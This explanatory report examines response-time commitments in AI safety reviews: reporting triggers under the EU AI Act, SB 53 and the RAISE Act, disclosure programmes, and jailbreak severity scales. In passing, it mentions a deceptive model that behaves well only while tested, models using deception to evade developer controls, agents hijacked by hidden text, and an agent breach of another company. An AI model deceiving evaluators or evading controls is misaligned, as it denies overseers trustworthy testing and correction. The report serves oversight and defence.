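# Response times and escalation in safety reviews of deployed AI systems

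## What an escalated safety review is and which steps are timed

An escalated safety review is a new examination of an AI system already in use, prompted by a specific concern. The concern might be that a chatbot has begun to give workable instructions for a toxin, or that hospital software gets children's doses wrong. Someone reports the concern, someone else sorts the report, and the case goes to a person with the authority to change or withdraw the system, who decides what to do. Lawmakers and companies have started to set maximum times for some of these steps but not others.

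The developer is the company that makes the model or system (EU law uses the word "provider"). The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses it in its own work or product. An authority is a public body with the power to receive reports about AI systems or to order changes to them. Some authorities can only receive reports.

### How a review differs from release testing and from monitoring

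Testers check whether a system is fit for release, but they will miss some problems. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, gives several reasons. Testing tools are immature, and the range of possible uses is huge. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems or hostile people, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

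Systems also change after release. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. This suddenly makes autonomous agents practical. These are programs in which the model works through long tasks by itself, and some are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. Testing the model under the old limit would have revealed little of this risk.

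Staff continuously monitor usage data, complaints and error rates for anything unusual, without focusing on a particular case. A review has a specific question, a person who must answer it and an end, so a time limit makes sense for a review but much less sense for monitoring.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI incidents through a set of escalation criteria and found that some harms, which they call "standing conditions", never take the form of an event. Their example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single report describes that, so nothing sets off a review. They propose a method from banking, where firms track fraud losses and escalate when the losses pass a set tolerance. An abnormal change in the rate of harm would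 then count as the event that triggers a review.

### The rules

Four sets of rules matter most here.

- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it obliges developers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities and investigate them.
- The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, and its safety chapter, as the European Commission explains, concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.
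- California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires companies that train the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- New York's RAISE Act places a similar duty on such companies, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports.

Some of these rules are not yet in force. The EU's 2026 amendment moved the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in Europe.

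The two kinds of incident in these laws are quite different. A serious incident, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, is a failure that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

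A critical safety incident is narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, contain the same four events for their reporting duties:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property;
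- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause applies before anyone is hurt. An escalated safety review requires neither kind of incident, only a credible concern. A case can therefore be urgent for the developer's staff even when no law requires a report. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials judged that even the 2026 breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell short of the state's threshold.

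### Who can start a review and who can end one

Almost anyone can raise a concern, but only some people can require anyone to review it. In California, SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, and requires the Office of Emergency Services to run a public reporting channel. The Office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. New York copied this wording. In the EU, under *Recital 170* to the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement should be entitled to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products under the Act.

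Under the two state laws, an outside researcher has no special standing and reports as a member of the public. The EU's one expert route is through a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with facts and reasons, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter but does not have to.

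Some employees are better placed. Under SB 53, a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices such a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Once the postponed obligations apply, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require a deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system and tell the developer and the authority if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. An authority can also act without waiting for a complaint. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison (2026), the US government did this in June 2026 with an export-control directive that led the company to disable its Claude Fable 5 model for all customers.

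Ending a review requires authority over the system, which the person who reported the problem almost never has. Within a developer, that authority belongs to a senior official. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes one laboratory where specialist safety and security teams investigate moderately severe alerts, with an executive-level safety officer and board-level oversight above them. A deployer can stop using the system itself, which protects its own patients or customers but not those of other deployers.

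Authorities' powers vary by jurisdiction. In the EU, the market surveillance authority must take its own measures after a serious incident. In California, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review a report and pass it to other parts of government, but not order a model off the market. Unless another law applies, the developer decides when a Californian review ends. If the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, even the developer can do little to stop its use. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their plan because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

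In the EU, "withdrawing" a system means stopping its further supply, while "recalling" it means getting back or disabling the copies that deployers already have. A withdrawal alone therefore does not stop faulty software that is already running in a hospital.

### The five time limits

A response-time commitment is a stated maximum time for one step. Each has a trigger, the event that starts the time period. Five commitments can apply to a single case, as the example below shows. The example and its days are invented and don't come from any law or company policy.

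| Time limit | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the reporter | Day 0: a hospital pharmacist tells the developer that its assistant reads children's weights in pounds as kilograms | Day 1: the developer replies and names a contact |
| Notifying an authority | Day 2: the developer's staff learn that a child has received an overdose | Day 5: the developer's report reaches the authority |
| Deciding | Day 1: staff rate the case as urgent and pass it to the head of safety | Day 9: the head of safety decides to switch off the dosing feature |
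| Carrying out the decision | Day 9: the decision | Day 11: the feature is off for every customer |
| Lifting the restriction | Day 30: engineers hand over a corrected version | Day 37: the feature returns |

The quick sorting on day 1 is called triage. The grade staff give the case ("urgent") is its severity level, which sets the time limits for the later steps.

No time limit in the example exceeds eight days, yet children were at risk for eleven days after the report and for an unknown time before it. An authority that checked only the notification would see a delay of three days. No time limit applies between day 11 and day 30, while the engineers repair the fault. A hospital that had come to depend on the feature would probably care more about this period than about anything else in the table.

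Laws cover the five steps unevenly. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all set a deadline for notifying an authority. *Article 73* of the AI Act also gives the authority a fixed period to take measures, but it requires the developer to investigate "without delay" and sets no fixed deadline. The two state laws set no deadline for the developer to make a decision or carry it out. Companies' plans can be just as uneven. In the scenario of O'Brien and colleagues, staff hold an emergency meeting, restrict the model and warn customers, but the only step with a stated length is the several months of follow-up before the restriction ends.

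### Four kinds of commitment

The same number of days can mean very different things depending on who can hold the company to it.

A legal deadline comes from a statute or regulation, and a public body can seek a penalty if the developer misses it. A contractual deadline binds the developer to a customer, and usually only that customer can complain. Contracts can also protect the developer. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree with customers in advance that they may restrict a model, which should make a sudden restriction easier to order.

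Companies' public promises are looser and often include no time limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chip maker NVIDIA a score of 75% for its escalation procedures. The passages it quotes in support mention rolling a model back to an earlier version, safety drills and warnings to other developers, but none specifies a number of hours or days. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the state attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. Including a time limit in that framework is voluntary, but missing it could lead to a lawsuit, so some companies will presumably leave it out.

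An internal target binds nobody outside the company, and managers can change it without telling anyone. Outsiders usually can't tell whether staff meet it or whether meeting it helps. The operator of the laboratory in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* admits that it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models, which pursue aims their makers did not intend.

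### Why people disagree about time limits

People can be harmed while a safety review is delayed. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak of its 2026 deepfake scandal. At that rate, each extra day of review would allow about 160,000 more images.

Rushing a review can also do harm. Customers build their work around a model, so restricting it over a false alarm can cut off people who need it. In the scenario of O'Brien and colleagues, the company exempts customers such as emergency services from its new limits for this reason. A rushed review can also clear a dangerous system because nobody had time to find a rare fault. Hurried work can spoil evidence too, so Article 73 requires a developer to inform the authorities before altering a system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause.

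Reviewers should not have unlimited time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that pulls a model risks its reputation and revenue, and may lose ground to less careful competitors. Without a time limit, these pressures all favour waiting. The case for short limits seems strongest for steps that are easy to correct, such as a reply or a first notification, and weakest for the final decision.

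Designers of procedures can make the choice less stark in several ways. An interim measure is a temporary order issued before the review is complete. In the hospital example, the head of safety could have switched off the dosing feature on day 1 and spent the next week finding out what was wrong. An extension grants extra time on stated grounds. The default at expiry is what happens automatically if time runs out before anyone decides. The system either stays up or comes down, so this rule settles in advance who is worse off when a reviewer is slow. A statement of reasons is the written explanation of a decision, including a decision not to act. It gives the pharmacist something to dispute if the developer clears the system too quickly.

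## Receiving a report and answering the person who sent it

Intake of a report has five steps. The reporter finds a channel, the developer acknowledges the report, someone makes a first assessment, the reporter gets progress updates, and the developer gives a closing answer. Companies copied most of this process from software security, where outsiders have reported faults to manufacturers for decades. It suits faults like a leaking database better than errors like an AI assistant giving the wrong dose because it confused pounds with kilograms.

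### Finding somewhere to report

Many AI companies offer no channel for reporting security faults. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for public disclosure policies, which explain how to report a fault, at 264 AI companies. They found no channel at 96 of them (36%). Only 8% of the companies that make models lacked one, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine-learning platforms. Another 21 companies gave a contact address and little else.

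Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, approached the problem from the reporter's side. They compared 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several public databases of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them tried out early versions of a new form by reporting flaws they had already found. The study identified five problems:

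- Researchers often didn't know that a channel existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic, or whether they could stay anonymous. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymity.
- Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and sorts them under different labels, so a reporter has to read the small print of each.
- The forms range from 7 fields to 53, yet most have no specific field for anything beyond the model's name. Developers also need to know the version, the user's location and whether the person used a website or another company's product.
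- Recipients rarely pass reports on. There is little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.
- Only one system gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, where merely possessing the evidence can be a crime.

Their proposal, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form for all of these recipients. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the submission ends and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The reporter can download the finished report without sending it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. The system stores no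 reports centrally.

The FLARE-AI form would save reporters a lot of work by sending one report to several recipients. Anthropic, by contrast, asks researchers who find a fault in several companies' services to write to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or gets them handled faster, and their comparison of the 12 systems does not cover response times. The form does not require anyone to reply. If a report goes to ten recipients, all or none of them might acknowledge it, and no single recipient is responsible for closing the case. Anyone adopting such a form should probably name a lead recipient for each report.

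### How long each step takes

Acknowledging a report is the easiest step to promise. Google sends an automatic reply with a tracking number. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to acknowledge a security report within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same. On the page for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults, OpenAI commits only to a "prompt initial response".

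Google gives the most detail about what happens after someone submits a report. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, staff sort new reports within a few days and look at urgent ones immediately. An engineer may then need up to two weeks to work out whether the fault is real. If it is, a panel decides on a reward in another two to three weeks. A reporter could therefore wait five or six weeks for the panel's decision, and the fix may take longer. Google doesn't guarantee these estimates, but it invites reporters to ask for an update when it misses them. This takes little effort and is useful because reporters know when a lack of response is unusual.

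Progress updates are the weakest step. Anthropic offers its "best efforts" to provide them, and OpenAI shares news when it has something "noteworthy". A reporter who hears nothing for a month can't tell whether an engineer is working on the fault or has forgotten it. A short message at a fixed interval, even one with no news, would tell them.

None of the three companies sets a firm deadline for its closing answer to the reporter. Anthropic promises to finish its investigation promptly and, where relevant, to confirm its repair plan "within an established timeline", but does not say how long that is. Google explains why it has closed a report, and the reporter can dispute the decision by replying on the same case.

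| Type of report | First reply | Updates | Closing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Within 3 business days | "Best efforts" | No stated time |
| OpenAI, security | Aims for 3 business days | When "noteworthy" | No stated time |
| Google, security | Automatic; sorting takes up to a few days | On request if Google misses its estimates | Reward decision 2–3 weeks after staff accept the report |
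| Model behaviour, all three | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Smaller companies mostly promise less. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, 65% of those mentioning AI faults had a section on response times, against 31% of the rest. Many of the 264 companies had no policy at all, so roughly a quarter of them had such a section. Some sections set a deadline, such as 90 days, while others contain only a phrase like "as soon as possible".

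A high volume of reports makes all of this harder. Google receives about 200 a week and warns that a low-priority report may wait a couple of weeks during busy periods. AI tools have made reports much easier to write, and SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared reward programme, had stopped accepting new reports because it was receiving too many. A company that promises a human reply within three days has to staff for its busiest week of the year or find a reliable way to filter out junk.

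### Reports about a model's behaviour

The pharmacist's report would not fit any of the three security programmes very well. Anthropic excludes problems with the content of a model's answers from its security policy and gives a separate email address for safety issues and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI has a feedback form, and Google directs people to the feedback function inside each product. None of the three companies gives a response time for these channels in the policies that set them up.

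A button inside the product is a reasonable way to collect data because it automatically captures the model version and the context of the conversation, which Google's engineers need for a diagnosis (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Google also told researchers that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But the button does little for someone who needs to know by Friday whether a hospital should stop using the software.

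Two newer channels narrow the gap slightly. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for reporting "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, if they expose information about biological threats. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for dangers such as an attacker's hidden text taking over a user's agent. Researchers must show that the hijack works at least half the time. The program still excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. The pharmacist's report might qualify under that clause, but if OpenAI applied the 50% rule to her case, an error in one dose out of ten would not count. OpenAI's announcement gives no response time.

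Piao and colleagues compared the companies' policies with 320 real incidents from a public database. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the policies focused on technical faults such as data theft. So the reporting channels that promise response times mostly cover the less common kind of incident.

### The rules borrowed from software security

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the manufacturer about a fault privately, allows a fixed time for a repair and then publishes. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between researchers and manufacturers. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a repair exists. On another page, it counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the manufacturer, which could be later. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using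 the fault, or later if the repair means changing an industry standard. CERT/CC considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and thinks a shorter limit wouldn't help.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for faults in widely used software, gives manufacturers 90 days to repair a fault it reports. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. If not, it publishes on day 90. Willis (2021), announcing this "90+30" rule for the team, wrote that the limit falls to 7 days when attackers are already exploiting the fault. A manufacturer that commits to a repair within 14 days after the main deadline can have those days as a grace period, but the details still come out by day 120 (Google Project Zero, 2019). For faults already under attack, the grace period is 3 days and the details come out by day 37.

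AI companies also set time limits for dealing with faults they find in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers faults that its models find. For reports from 1 January 2027, the company aims to publish after 30 days for serious faults and 45 days for others, down from 90. If the recipient hasn't answered within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the case to an outside coordinator. It has set no comparable deadline for resolving the reports it receives. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict publication dates for the faults OpenAI finds.

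### Why the threat of publication works

A manufacturer loses little by leaving a fault unrepaired while it is secret. Once the fault is public, customers complain and attackers can use it. Because the manufacturer knows the publication date in advance, its managers can compare the cost of a repair with the cost of bad press. A researcher without legal power can create this pressure with a credible intention to publish. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that hard-to-reach companies often become easier to reach after someone publishes a fault or two without them.

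Project Zero's record supports this. When the team started in 2014, some repairs took more than six months. In 2019 manufacturers dealt with 97.7% of its reports within 90 days, according to Dark Reading's *Google's Project Zero Policy Change Mandates 90-Day Disclosure*. This large improvement may also have had other causes.

Recent figures are also good, although Google's product teams have missed deadlines set by the company's own researchers. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* publicly lists the team's reports. By 3 November 2026, manufacturers had closed 57 of the reports made that year, 54 of them within 90 days and half within 42 days. Six more were unfixed past the team's 90-day deadline, and five of those concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones. The oldest of the six had waited more than seven months.

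Threatening to publish a fault only speeds up its repair if the recipient has the staff to respond. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 faults to 680 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and knew that 629 of the faults had been repaired. Some of the other reports were presumably recent, but a shorter deadline won't produce more volunteers. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with each project before sending large batches of reports.

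The companies' own terms can also weaken the threat of publication. OpenAI's bounty rules require researchers to keep a fault confidential until the company authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic wants researchers to wait for its written notice and sets no end date, though it says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Still, a researcher who follows these terms gives up the freedom to publish without the company's permission, which is what makes the 45-day and 90-day limits effective. A fairer clause would release the researcher automatically after a fixed period.

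### Why a model flaw is harder to fix

An engineer can often fix a software fault by changing a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and there may be no faulty line to change. OpenAI excludes model safety problems from its security bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Kotsovinos and Flynn write that the remedy is long-term safety training across the whole model.

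It can also be hard to confirm that the flaw exists. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the same input may not produce the same output twice, so when reviewers fail to reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether the report is wrong or the problem is just rare. If a fault appears in 1% of independent attempts, a reviewer who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. It takes about 300 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. A fault can also disappear and return as the company retrains the model. A reporter who sends the exact prompt, the model version and the number of successful and failed attempts can save the reviewers days of work.

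These difficulties are real, but companies sometimes cite them too broadly. Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave for excluding AI faults. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behaviour expected, and five cited problems with reproducing it. Only two argued that they couldn't patch it. Most of these exclusions rest on a judgement about whether the problem matters to security, but a wrong dose can seriously harm a patient even if no attacker is involved.

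Publication is also riskier for model flaws. People can use a published jailbreak without technical skill, and it may work on several companies' models. But a company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter or switch off a feature for every user at once. Users don't have to install an update, so the extra 30 days in Project Zero's rule would serve little purpose.

Developers could adapt the software rules by setting a deadline for answering the reporter but none for the permanent repair. By day 30, say, the developer would have to tell the reporter whether its staff had reproduced the problem, what temporary restriction they had applied and when they would look at it again. Project Zero has also tried a milder kind of publicity that seems well suited to AI. Since July 2025, as Willis (2025) announced, the team has published the manufacturer's name, the product, the date of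 the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a fault, but not the technical details. The same notice about a model would put pressure on the developer without showing anyone how to exploit the fault.

### Employees

Employees often see a danger first, but they can't safely threaten to publish it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to regularly update employees who use it on the investigation and any action taken. California gives no such right to an outsider who reports the same danger.

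The same law protects the safety staff it covers against retaliation. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they can bring their own lawsuit against the developer and ask a court for an urgent order. The developer must also tell them about these rights, through a permanent notice at work or in writing every year.

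Anthropic describes three channels for its own staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for breaches of its safety policy. It gives no response times in this description. Anonymity makes replying harder because the company can't email the person. The company needs something like a case number and a mailbox that the employee can check without logging in under their own name, or a legal right to updates is of little use.

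### A legal right to an answer

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority, including a reporter who has had no adequate response from the company. The authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply. Article 89 gives a similar right, also without a deadline, to companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model. They must supply the facts and explain which provisions they think the model's developer has broken.

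Other fields of safety law do better by setting deadlines for a response. In the United States, anyone can petition the federal road safety regulator to investigate a suspected vehicle defect, including one in driver-assistance software. The regulator must grant or deny the petition by a statutory deadline and publish its reasons for any denial. In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets eligible organisations bring a "super-complaint" to the communications regulator, Ofcom, about serious harm across online services, and Ofcom must respond within a time limit.

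Under both procedures, the petitioner gets a decision by a known date, though the regulator may not agree. In the American case, a refusal is published, so other people can criticise it. A similar right for AI complaints would take up authorities' staff time, and campaigners could flood them with weak cases. The British approach limits that risk by restricting who may complain, but it shuts out the lone pharmacist, who would have to persuade an eligible organisation to take up her case.

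## Rating urgency and deciding when the clock starts

A 15-day deadline can fall on very different dates depending on what starts the clock. If a company promises to report "within 15 days of an incident", its lawyers could count from the day of the harm, the day an employee first heard of it, the day engineers linked it to the AI, or the day a committee confirmed the link.

These dates can be weeks apart. In the hospital example, suppose a child received an overdose three days before the pharmacist wrote to the developer on day 0. The developer's staff learned of the overdose on day 2. On day 4 they reproduced the confusion between pounds and kilograms, which made it reasonably likely that the assistant had caused the overdose. A committee confirmed this on day 20.

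| Trigger | Day it occurs | 15-day limit ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm itself | Day −3 | Day 12 | The developer may not know about it yet |
| First awareness | Day 2 | Day 17 | A company can avoid finding out |
| Reasonable likelihood that the AI caused it | Day 4 | Day 19 | A slow investigation postpones it |
| Formal determination | Day 20 | Day 35 | The company picks the date |

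The day of the harm is the only starting date the company can't influence, but using it can be unfair. A developer that learns of an overdose three weeks later may miss the deadline before it can act. Counting from the event works best when the company is certain to see it happen, for example when its own staff switch off a safety filter.

Starting the clock when a company becomes aware of an incident is fairer than starting it when the incident occurs, but it rewards companies that don't look for incidents. A developer that monitors its systems closely will learn of more incidents, and face more deadlines, than one that doesn't read incoming reports. One remedy is to start the clock when a message arrives at any published channel, even if nobody has opened it. The procedure also has to specify whose knowledge counts, since a support agent may hear about a fault weeks before the safety team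 does.

Starting the clock only when a causal link seems likely filters out coincidences, because sick children sometimes get worse for reasons unrelated to software. But the developer usually does this analysis alone and can delay the answer by assigning the work to one busy engineer. A formal determination leaves a clear record, which is useful inside a company, but it needs its own deadline, say three days after the first alert.

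### What European and Californian law count from

Article 73 of the AI Act combines two triggers, as Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* explains. A developer of a high-risk system must report immediately once it has established a causal link or found one reasonably likely. There is also an outer limit, 15 days in the ordinary case, which runs from awareness. In the example, the developer would have to report on day 4 and could not defend a report after day 17. (If the assistant were a medical device, medical-device law would govern this report instead, and Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights.)

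The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts an AI failure as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Indirect causes count too, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result. The Commission excludes harm from unexpected errors by users. The developer in the example might therefore argue that the hospital should have entered the weights in kilograms, and that no time limit ever started.

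The draft does not define "aware". In its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, the Commission treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty", according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This gives companies time to rule out false alarms, but it would fit badly in the AI Act. Companies normally find a link likely before they are certain of it, so the outer limit would start later than the duty it is supposed to back up. A better definition for Article 73 would be the moment when someone at the company learns of the harm and has any reason to connect it with the system.

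Some doubts shouldn't delay a report. The Commission's shorter, two-day limit for critical infrastructure applies only to irreversible disruption, and nobody may know by then whether the disruption is irreversible. The Commission still wants an initial report in that case, and Article 73 allows a developer to submit an incomplete one. The same approach would make sense when the cause is still uncertain. Authorities would receive some reports that turn out to need no action, but they could close these quickly.

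For a deployer, such as a hospital, the clock starts when it identifies a serious incident. It must then inform the developer "immediately", which the Commission reads as within 24 hours. If the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours, the developer's obligations pass to the deployer. This protects the public, but it also means that developers who don't respond to reports can shift work to their customers.

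California's SB 53 starts the clock when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but it doesn't define discovery. Discovery could mean the first alert or the later conclusion that the event meets every part of the legal definition. The two may be far apart, particularly under the deception clause, where staff have to judge whether a model's behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A cautious company would log the time of the first alert and count from there.

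### Incidents that build up slowly

Some incidents have no obvious first day. The Commission would count a breach of fundamental-rights obligations as a serious incident only if it significantly affects rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender. Each rejection looks ordinary by itself, and the breach becomes visible only when someone compares many of them, so the clock starts only if someone makes that comparison.

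Developers of general-purpose models may group similar incidents into one report if they submit it by the deadline for the earliest one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. Grouping saves paperwork, but a developer that notices the pattern only at the tenth incident may have already missed the deadline for the first.

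Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which set thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 10% of users or a duration of more than 24 hours. Firms must also add up failures with the same root cause. An AI developer could likewise decide in advance how many similar complaints, over what period, start a review. The day the count reaches that number is then the trigger, and an auditor can check it.

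### Weekends and acknowledgements

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), time periods start on the working day after the event. If the event happens on a Friday, a two-day limit runs from Monday to the end of Tuesday. This is sensible for paperwork but less so for urgent harms, because a model that is helping people attack power stations on Friday will probably still be doing so on Saturday.

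It isn't clear how far the rule in Article 12 extends. Its wording covers time limits under the whole AI Act, but the regulation's stated subject is only how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and fines their developers. Reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities instead, so developers filing them shouldn't count on the extra weekend.

Under Article 14, a document sent to the Commission counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. A developer who files on the last day could therefore be counted as late if the acknowledgement goes out the next morning. Anyone copying these rules would do better to treat a readable file as received when it is sent, since the sender can prove that time.

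### Two scales for rating jailbreaks

Laws already grade urgency crudely by outcome. The AI Act, for example, allows less time to report a death than other serious harm to health. This doesn't work when nobody has been hurt yet. For jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, the industry has drafted two scales that try to measure the danger in advance.

Anthropic published the Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft (CJS) in July 2026, after working on it with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has four axes:

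- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Reviewers add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is possible soon or if combining the jailbreak with another open flaw makes it worse, but they may not lower it. This is a good rule for a company that rates its own products, because commercial pressure mostly pushes ratings down.

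The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The total gives a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can move that rating up or down. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

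### One case scored on both

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account finds a jailbreak after a week of looking for weaknesses in a model. The jailbreak makes the model give expert-level help with two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, help that no other available tool provides. A novice could reuse it with one message. The researcher tells only the developer.

| Factor | Anthropic's CJS draft | Forum's framework |
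|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 out of 4: expert-level results with severe consequences | 3 out of 3: as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | High: works on several kinds of attack | 3: covers two unrelated categories |
| Ease of use | High: needs one message and no special skill | 3: a novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | 0: a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | 1 or 2: harder than looking it up, but needs no special access or large budget |

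The two scales differ only in how they score discovery. Under the CJS draft, the score falls to zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique private. The Forum's component, as Tom's Hardware describes it, depends on how hard the technique is to find, and a second researcher could find this one next week. The Forum's version seems safer for setting a deadline because the developer cannot know who else has found the flaw.

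Now suppose someone posts the technique online. The discovery score and the overall rating rise to the maximum on both scales. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports worked examples in which a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. The model is as dangerous as it was the day before, but staff have less time to act. They should therefore rate a case again whenever the facts change, and the procedure should state what happens to the deadline. If a new rating sets a three-day limit, counting from the original report could make the case overdue at once. Counting from the new rating gives staff a target they can meet, provided the first rating was reasonable.

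Neither scale suits the pharmacist's report. Both measure what an attacker gains, and a dosing error gives an attacker nothing, so it would be rated CJS-0 on the CJS scale. A developer that used one of these scales for all its incoming reports would rank a fault that causes overdoses in children below a jailbreak that produces slightly better phishing emails. The developer needs a second scale for ordinary failures, based on the likely harm and the number of people exposed.

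### A baseline that moves

Both scales compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do, which changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have rated high, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

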